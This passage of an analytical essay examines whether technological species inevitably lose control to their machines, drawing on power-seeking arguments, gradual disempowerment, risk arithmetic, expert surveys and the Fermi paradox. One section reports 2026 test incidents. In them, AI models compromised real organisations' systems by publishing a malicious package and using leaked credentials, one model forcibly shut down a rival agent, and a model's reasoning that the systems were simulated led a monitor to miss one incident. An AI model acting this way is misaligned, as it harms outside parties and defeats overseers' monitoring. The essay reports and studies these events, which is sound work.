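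Many people skip this analysis and compare us to the apes instead. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. The comparison does show that a species can be driven to extinction without being hated. People cleared forests for farmland and timber and hunted apes for meat, but few did so out of hostility to apes.

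But the damage came from what people wanted as well as what they could do. Once governments and conservationists wanted mountain gorillas to survive, numbers rose from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, although the difference in intelligence between the two species hadn't changed. Using the analogy to predict our extinction assumes that machines' goals will conflict with our survival, which is the point in dispute. The analogy is better evidence for domination, since even protected gorillas live where humans allow them to.

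### Power as a means to almost any goal

Steve Omohundro proposed a source of conflict in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using examples such as a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Extra computers would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire them.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divides the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. If both are true, a machine could come into conflict with its makers even if none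 of its goals concerned them.

A small calculation shows why the second thesis is plausible and where it could fail. Suppose a machine can either let its makers switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes. Staying on is better unless the shutdown outcome ranks first, so it is better for nine goals out of ten. If the machine could choose among 999 outcomes by staying on, that would be better for 999 goals out of 1,000.

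The calculation assumes that a machine's goals are picked "at random", but engineers do not pick goals that way. If they could reliably train a machine to rank obeying a shutdown order first, it would not matter how many other possible goals favour resistance. The dispute is therefore largely about how much control training gives engineers over a machine's goals.

Joe Carlsmith made this explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written in 2021. Simplified, and without its deadline of 2070, the argument has these premises:

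1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable machines that make plans and understand what power would gain them.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build machines that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that people still find attractive to use.
4. Some of the machines in use do seek power in such ways, and do great damage.
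5. Some of them go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, permanently.

Carlsmith adds that this would be an existential catastrophe, which is a value judgement rather than a forecast. The previous section's arguments about competition mostly support the second premise. They also give the third some support, because a company in a hurry may release a machine it does not fully understand, but they do not show that safe machines are much harder to build.

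Bales distinguishes between narrow and broad goals. A program with a narrow goal might advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share. One with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means. The share adviser needs few resources and has no use for control of civilisation, while the second program could always use more of both. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether advanced machines will have broad goals. Training might also give them firm limits on the means they use, and it may be easier to specify good goals for systems that understand ordinary language. But companies have a commercial reason to build machines that can pursue a project for months, and such machines would have broader goals than the share adviser.

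Even a machine with broad goals might have little reason to rule people. Bales points out that it would need to be strong enough to overpower them, but not so strong that it had nothing to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. If abilities grow smoothly, machines will pass through this middle range, though possibly not for long. Even then, force would have to work better than trade. Nations often prefer to trade because war is costly and its outcome uncertain, and people under attack could retaliate with whatever machines they still controlled.

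The argument for extinction doesn't need the middle range. A machine with unlimited ambitions might use up everything within reach, whether or not people were a threat. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of this, wrote in a line Bales quotes, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". This argument requires a much stronger assumption about the machine's goals than the argument for domination does. Bales finds the case for disempowerment fairly strong given Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

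### What models did when tests reached real systems

Some recent evidence about how machines pursue goals comes from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A fourth case came to light in August.

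In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described the four incidents, which involved seven runs, and analysed the first three in depth. Each run was an exercise in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and each worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

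Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as Omohundro would have predicted, on a small scale, when it sought money, accounts and access because they were useful for finishing an exercise. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened the account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

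Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting the model partway through the run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The other models behaved differently:

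- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. In most of the reruns, however, it continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

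Anthropic's own interpretation changed over these months. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists among a critic's complaints a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

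Both descriptions are partly true. The incidents would not have happened if the internet had been disconnected as intended. The models also pursued nothing beyond the exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done, so the cases fall far short of what Carlsmith's fifth premise describes. They do bear on Bales's distinction, because a narrow goal was enough to make a model take other people's resources, but not to make it try to keep them for later.

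The design of the tests limits what anyone can infer about ordinary use. The models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely without them. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, but that was also a hacking test. In a simulated version of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is encouraging, but every time the newer models did harm, their output correctly identified the scenario as a simulation.

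The incidents are even weaker evidence about technological species in general. A few companies on one planet built all the models, using similar methods and training them on human writing. Another species might build its machines in ways nobody here has tried.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addressed the separate question of whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. It put the risk from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. One of its central claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal. It also listed ways the assessment could be wrong, for instance if abilities or inclinations changed suddenly as models grew.

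Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

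If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, that reassurance won't last as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave much wider access, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. Better safeguards may be in place before models gain dangerous abilities, but neither review tried to forecast which will come first.

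### Selection among competing machines

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that harmful goals could spread even if most machines started with good ones. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some variants spread faster than others. Machines can meet all three, because developers produce many versions, build new ones from the most successful and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour machines that gain influence, deceive when it helps them and are hard to replace.

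Even a small growth advantage can make selfish machines the majority if it lasts. Suppose that machines which spend part of their income on human welfare grow in number by 10% a year, while selfish machines, which spend nothing on it, grow by 12%. If the selfish machines start as 1% of the total, they become the majority after about 255 years. If they grow by 20% a year instead, it takes about 53. But in the first case, a tax that cut the selfish machines' growth by two percentage points would keep them at 1% indefinitely, and so would an enforceable rule against copying them.

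Selection does not always favour selfishness, either. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and they now choose between machines in a similar way. Butler pictured people breeding machines for usefulness like this, and as long as people do the choosing, an openly disobedient machine will sell badly. But buyers and trainers can select only for what they notice. A machine that only seems helpful will do as well as one that is, and it may do better if it saves money by cutting corners where nobody checks. Human preferences would matter even less once machines chose which machines to build.

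Selection also requires variation. Living things copy their genes with errors, whereas a computer can copy a program exactly and verify the result. A single authority that controlled all copying could therefore stop machines from evolving. But it would hold enormous power, and its goals would then matter more than any selection pressure.

Other writers see safety in having many machines. Bales notes that if no single machine has a decisive advantage, people could ally with some machines against others, and the risk of retaliation might persuade an ambitious machine to trade instead of fight. A little evidence suggests that machines would not automatically unite. A Japanese account of the risk report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, describes a controlled experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and scores. Mythos 5 forcibly shut down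 a rival agent, though the rivalry did not protect anyone.

Using machines to monitor other machines has produced mixed results. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught these behaviours. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

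Alliances also carry the risk that one ally ends up ruling the other, even if it keeps its word. The people of Tlaxcala joined the Spanish in 1519 against their old enemy, the Aztec empire. They won and received privileges for their help, but they ended up under Spanish rule.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Machines could also displace their makers without seizing anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a larger reason is that these systems need people to function, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

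People are both the main workers and the main customers in the economy. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. If machines do a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Workers then lose income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces. The process may look harmless at first, since in a simplified model the paper presents, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the economy more dependent on them.

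Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Even a dictatorship relies on large numbers of people to obey without constant force. A state that taxed machine companies and used machines for its army and administration would need little consent from its citizens, and would have much less reason to educate them or listen to them.

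Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. If machines could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology might persist no matter how many of its human followers died.

People could try to defend their position in one of these systems by using another, for example by voting for a tax on automation. But companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and the contest becomes less equal as they grow richer and voters grow poorer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

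This scenario requires neither a hostile machine nor a sudden leap in capability. Every machine in it could do exactly what its owner asked. Machines need only keep getting better and cheaper until they can replace people in nearly every role. In a *Superintelligence*-style takeover, there is a moment when someone might shut the machine down, but here there may be none. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event, though a crisis may trigger the final collapse once society has become fragile enough.

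How badly people fare depends on how far the process goes. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues call it, is a comfortable form of domination. People may be richer than today, through investments or a state income, but they have a shrinking say in how the economy develops. Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, describes the end point as a fully automatic industry that leaves people with roles such as owner, taxpayer and recipient of benefits. Tivy argues that these privileges would last only if people kept some real power over the machines, or if the machines' own goals protected them.

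Under absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, which can happen even while their incomes rise. If human incomes grew by 2% a year, but machine industry pushed up the price of land and energy by 5% a year, the amount of land and energy people could afford would halve about every 24 years. In a comparable case, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors did their work and farmers stopped breeding them. Unlike horses, people can own land and vote. They would have to lose the use of those advantages for disempowerment to lead to extinction, and that is a bigger step than losing their jobs.

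There is some reason to doubt that they would. Pensioners produce little, yet they have considerable political influence in many democracies. States that live on oil revenue offer a rough test of what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens' taxes. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say in government, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently outlast one of the conditions that supported them. Neither case is conclusive, because pensioners live among working relatives and the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it.

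*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still needed for a fifth of all work, they would keep some of their bargaining power. A slow process also gives people time to react, unlike a sudden takeover, but they would have to recognise the problem while the economy seemed to be thriving.

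The mechanism may not carry over to other species, because it relies on markets, rival states and a habit of rewarding people for being useful. Humans already make an exception for infants, whom they feed without expecting work in return. A species that treated all its members that way might lose much less by automating everything.

### When the makers choose succession

Moravec and Sutton, who see machines as humanity's offspring, would not regard all of these outcomes as losses. Parents do not usually see it as a defeat when their children take over. If a society understood what it was handing over, was free to refuse and agreed anyway, it would be odd to say that the machines had taken control by force or stealth.

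These conditions are hard to meet, though. Someone who hands over power because a rival is about to do so has not chosen freely. In gradual disempowerment, people might agree to every step without ever agreeing to the result, just as millions of people chose to buy cars without choosing the traffic. The choice would also bind later generations, who could not undo it if they no longer controlled the machines.

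Approval "by the makers' own lights" depends on what the machines would do with the future. People who hope their successors will value friendship, curiosity or beauty need a reason to expect that machines will. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone is not such a reason. Someone who cares only that intelligence continues has less to worry about.

Bales adds that if machines had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence in a shared society. That would be a reason to treat them fairly once they existed, but it would not follow that people should want to create them.

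## What "almost certain" would require

American intelligence analysts reserve "almost certain" for events they consider 95% to 99% likely. Much lower probabilities can justify alarm, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. A good case for taking the danger from machines seriously can therefore fall far short of showing that disaster is almost certain.

### Multiplying the steps

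The full claim has five links, from machines as able as their makers to the same outcome for almost every technological species. If each link is 90% likely and they are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For a total of 95%, each link would have to be about 99% likely, and for a total of 99%, about 99.8%, which is more confidence than most predictions about a society's future deserve.

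The links are probably not independent. For example, if machines could easily improve beyond human level, they would also be more likely to take the leading role. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a world where intelligence readily brings power, and that each link is 99% likely to hold in such a world but only 9% likely in any other. Each link still has an overall probability of 90%, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 86%. Correlation can't raise it above 90%, because a chain of claims is never more probable than its least probable link.

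Carlsmith allows for correlation by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these estimates is mathematically correct, but the estimates themselves may be too low. People find it hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and many are reluctant to put any single step above 90%. Someone who gives every step 90% will arrive at 35% if they split an argument into ten steps, and at 12% if they split the same argument into twenty.

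The same method can make human control look less likely. Keeping people in charge might require that researchers find a reliable way to train machines, companies use it, rival states do the same, inspectors catch cheats, and later generations keep up the effort. At 90% each, the five steps also multiply to 59%. Control and loss of control can't both be 59% likely, so at least one of the lists must be misleading. Perhaps some of the steps aren't needed, or the estimates ignore how closely the steps are connected.

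Multiplication also understates the danger if there are several routes to the same outcome. Machines might seize power, selection might favour selfish ones, or people might gradually lose their influence. If each route independently had a 50% chance of leading to a loss of control, the chance that at least one did would be 87.5%. Each would need a chance of about 78% for the total to reach 99%.

But all three routes require very capable machines in widespread use. If that is only 90% likely, adding more routes that depend on it cannot raise the total above 90%. The routes also lead to different outcomes. Gradual disempowerment could leave people comfortable, so adding its probability to that of a violent takeover gives an estimate for domination or worse, which is higher than the estimate for extinction.

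### Risk over thousands of years

Even a small risk becomes a near-certainty if it lasts long enough. If a species has a 0.1% chance of losing control each year, its chance of still being in control after n years is 0.999ⁿ. That is about 90% after a century, but only about 0.005% after 10,000 years, which is a short time in the history of a planet.

The result is very different if the risk falls. The table compares a constant risk of 0.1% a year with two risks that start at that level and then fall. One halves every century. The other is half its original level in the second century, a third in the third, and so on.

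| Yearly risk | Still in control after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Divided by the number of the century | 75% | 60% | 0% |

The long-run figure depends on the sum of all the yearly risks. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the first century adds 10% (100 × 0.1%), the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and the sum never exceeds 20%. For small yearly risks, the chance of staying in control is close to e to the power of minus the sum, and e^−0.2 is about 82%. If the risk started at 1% a year instead, the long-run chance would be only about 13%. In the last row the sum is 10% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of still being in control after a million years is 38%.

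An argument from long time spans therefore works only if we can be confident that the risk won't fall fast enough for the species to have a real chance of keeping control for good. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 0.1% a year for ever, but gives a 10% chance that it will halve every century. They should then give the species about an 8% chance of keeping control for good. To be 99% sure that the species will eventually lose control, they would have to put the chance of the halving at about 1.2% or less.

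The risk could fall if researchers found reliable ways to train and monitor machines, if states enforced an agreement on what anyone may build, or if trustworthy machines helped stop others from building dangerous ones. Accidents short of disaster could also persuade governments to act. The risk could persist, though, because nobody can unlearn how to build a capable machine, and as algorithms improve, more people can build one with ordinary equipment. Rivals may weaken safeguards after a long quiet period, and each new generation of machines could bring back a problem that engineers had solved for the last one.

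Recent forecasts imply that the annual risk will fall, but they extend only to 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress by 2030 was slow, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the estimates rose to 5% and 10%. The higher estimates imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. These rates are rough, because the medians for different dates may come from different people. The experts were also asked only about mass death, so their estimates exclude a bloodless takeover.

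A species can also stop being at risk without ever losing control to its machines. Suppose that each year it has a 0.1% chance of losing control for good and a 0.3% chance of securing control for good. Only one in four such species will ever lose control. For the proportion to reach 99%, losing control would have to be 99 times as likely each year as all the other ways the risk could end combined. Those include war, disease and asteroid impacts, since a species that they destroy can't later lose control to its machines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed only about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI, even assuming rapid AI progress.

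### What one unfinished case can support

Humans, the only known technological species, have built machines that outperform them at many intellectual tasks but haven't yet lost the leading role. Evolution can therefore produce a species able to build such machines, but we can't tell from this one unfinished case how often such species lose control of them.

Even one completed case would be weak evidence about the rest. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the 18th century. Suppose we start by assuming that the proportion of cases that end a given way is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and then see n cases that all end that way. The chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With no completed cases, this is 1/2. If machines took over the Earth tomorrow, it would rise to 2/3. Reaching 99% would require 98 species in a row to end the same way. The starting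 assumption is debatable, but a single case can't justify moving from real uncertainty to near-certainty without a further argument.

Scientists can sometimes generalise safely from one case. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure copper can predict it for every other sample, because all pure copper has the same structure. A similar argument about technological species would need a cause that operates in nearly all of them. The laws of physics do, and they allow signals to travel much faster through a chip than along a nerve. Competition between rivals might be almost as general, but venture capital and the training methods of a few American and Chinese companies are not.

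Our survival so far isn't very reassuring either. Machines that could plausibly threaten humanity are very recent, and only members of a surviving species can ask the question.

For these reasons, we can't simply extend a high estimate of humanity's risk to every species. Someone who puts our risk at 90% may be 90% sure that some general mechanism makes nearly every technological species lose control, which leaves a 10% chance that no such mechanism exists. Or they may think that each species independently faces a 90% risk, in which case about 100,000 species in every million would escape. Neither view makes it almost certain that almost all species lose control. The absence of visible civilisations is the only evidence we have about other species.

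### Surveys and forecasts

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the typical estimate was far from certainty. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median had been 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

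That wording combines extinction with domination and sets no time limit. Even so, respondents don't seem to have added up risks over thousands of years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It covered 2,778 researchers and also used several versions of the question. The version without a time limit produced a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For the next 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%. A 14.4% risk in every century would compound to 79% over ten centuries. Most respondents may have been thinking of a single dangerous transition, or paid little attention to the time limit.

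The results also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, on a slightly different question. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it used. Skill at building AI also doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

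*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier forecasting project that brought together 22 informed people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with a strong record in general forecasting, put it at 0.12%, so averaging the two groups would give a figure that almost none of the participants believed.

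### Individual estimates

Some people at leading AI companies give much higher figures over much shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article that reported this, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), shortened the period in its opening summary to "this decade", which has only about four years left. In interviews reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers acknowledged that their sample was unrepresentative, partly because people with something to say were more likely to agree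 to an interview.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, from September 2026, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, so his estimates imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years.

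Christiano connects the danger to one development, the automation of AI research, which could lead very quickly to superintelligence. If people got through that transition with reliable safeguards, the risk might fall sharply. His reasoning therefore doesn't support assuming that a 15% risk would recur every three years, which would give humanity about a 0.4% chance of avoiding disaster for a century.

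*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains three public lectures that Christiano gave in November. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that machines pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that people would be powerless to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require extinction. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped people would take more care, which would make the real chance much lower. He said any number was a subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model or set of comparable cases from which to calculate a probability.

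A few people do give estimates high enough to count as "almost certain". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and more than 95% for Yudkowsky, but less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment.

One argument for a figure above 90%, written in 2023 by someone who largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook, rests on three claims. The first is that human-level thinking can't be especially hard to create, because evolution produced it without foresight. The second is that such thinking is extremely powerful, and deadly when directed at the wrong goal. The third is that human values need not play any recognisable part in the goals of the first superhuman machines. This last claim is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis,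 which leaves open how well training can shape a machine's goals, so the argument also needs a reason to expect training to fail almost every time.

The estimate also assumes that no drastic, internationally coordinated effort slows the development of AI. The argument's author considered such an effort very unlikely, but that is a political forecast, and the overall probability depends heavily on it. If the risk were 95% without such an effort, and there were a 20% chance of one that removed the danger, the overall risk would be 76%.

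## What the silence of the sky shows

Astronomers have searched for signs of other civilisations for more than sixty years and have found none. Some writers take this silence as a sign that nearly every technological species dies out because of its machines, which might explain why the galaxy looks empty. The silence is good evidence for this only if it would be much less likely otherwise, and the galaxy would look just as empty if hardly any such species had ever arisen.

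### The Fermi paradox, the Drake equation and the Great Filter

In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi was walking to lunch at Los Alamos with three colleagues when one of them mentioned a New Yorker cartoon of aliens stealing public trash cans, according to Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Fermi returned to the topic over the meal and asked where everybody was. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) traces the same puzzle to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in 1933 and credits Michael Hart with rediscovering it in 1975.

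The Fermi paradox comes from comparing the age of the galaxy, about ten billion years, with the time needed to spread across it. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years, and if it could build copies of itself along the way, a single launch might eventually reach every star. Frank Tipler made this argument in 1980 and concluded that no other civilisation exists. More recently, the astronomer David Kipping has defended a figure of 650,000 years for filling the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) explains that Kipping also asks why machines haven't spread between galaxies.

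The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect now:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of those where a detectable civilisation appears. L is the average number of years such a civilisation stays detectable. The terms before L multiply to give the rate at which detectable civilisations appear. If one appears every century and each stays detectable for 1,000 years, there are about ten at any time.

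In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson introduced the idea of a Great Filter, the step or steps that stop nearly all matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, lists nine steps from Hanson's account: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals, a civilisation like ours, and an explosion of colonies. If the very unlikely step comes early, humans are already past it, but if it lies between a civilisation like ours and the colonies, our prospects are poor. The silence shows only that the whole sequence is rare, so placing the filter at any one step requires further argument.

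### Garrett's one or two civilisations

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that the filter may be AI. He compares how fast two technologies develop. AI research needs mostly data and computing power, while settling other planets means overcoming limits of energy, materials and biology. Garrett expects every civilisation to develop superintelligence first, while all its members still live on one planet and a single disaster can kill them all. If they had settled several planets, survivors elsewhere could learn from the disaster. On this account, a civilisation stays detectable for only about 100 to 200 years.

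Garrett then sets the product of the three astronomical terms in the Drake equation at 0.1, and the product of the three terms for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1. That gives N ≈ 0.01L, or one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time. With so few, it is no surprise that radio surveys have found nothing.

Only the astronomical figure rests on much evidence. Garrett describes the value for life, intelligence and technology as highly optimistic and says that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The lifetime follows from the assumption that AI destroys civilisations before they can settle other planets, which is the hypothesis under discussion.

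Very different inputs give the same value of N. If the terms for life, intelligence and technology came to 0.0001 instead of 0.1, civilisations could last 150,000 years on average and N would still be 1.5. If they came to one in a hundred million, the average could be 1.5 billion years. The null result is compatible with Garrett's short lifetimes, but it doesn't favour them over these alternatives.

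The surveys also don't show that N is as low as one or two. Radio emissions like ours would be detectable from only about 60 light years away. If 10,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy's disc, the nearest would typically be several hundred light years from us, and we could easily have missed them all. A powerful beam would carry much further, but as Garrett points out, the largest radio telescopes cover only a tiny part of the sky at once.

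Because L is an average, a few long-lived civilisations can also raise it greatly. Suppose that 99 civilisations in 100 last 150 years and the other lasts a million years. The average is then about 10,000 years, and Garrett's formula gives about 100 civilisations instead of one or two. To keep N at one or two, he has to assume that almost no civilisations are long-lived.

A year later, in *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) used the same arithmetic to reach a nearly opposite conclusion. He again multiplied 0.01 by 100 to 200 years, but the years now measured how long we could detect a civilisation rather than how long it survives. Suppose its technology improves a millionfold between when its signals become detectable and when it moves on to something our instruments can't pick up. That is about 20 doublings, so if the technology doubles every five years, we have about a century to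 notice it. Civilisations could then be common and live for millions of years, possibly as machines, and radio surveys would still find nothing.

### Machines that outlive their makers

Machines that replaced their makers would still exist, and they could spread through the galaxy more easily than living things. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argues that AI is therefore a poor candidate for the Great Filter unless the machines also die out or always choose not to expand.

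Garrett's own figures strengthen this objection. A rate of 0.01 a year means one new civilisation every century, or 50 million in the last five billion years. If just one had left behind machines that spread through the galaxy, those machines would have had ample time to get here. Garrett accepts that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel.

Garrett's answer is that makers and machines perish together. In one disaster he describes, rival powers hand military decisions to AI, a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both the makers and the machines that still depend on them. But he also describes a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers and kills them with an engineered virus. In that case the machines survive, so the makers' extinction doesn't explain the silence. Joint collapse fits the silence better,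 but it leaves no machine civilisation to succeed the makers.

The machines may also stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes an argument that the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published in May 2026. Popov expects civilisations to become too complex for their members to manage, so they leave more and more of the big decisions to AI. If the main reasons for colonising the galaxy are prestige and romance, rational machines would have no reason to do it.

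*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) gives two other reasons for staying at home. Builders may fear what self-copying probes could turn into, and each new star system adds less to what they already know. Corbet assumes that technology levels off not far above ours, so even meeting other civilisations would eventually become dull. He concedes that the weakest part of the argument may be that every civilisation in the galaxy has to make the same decision.

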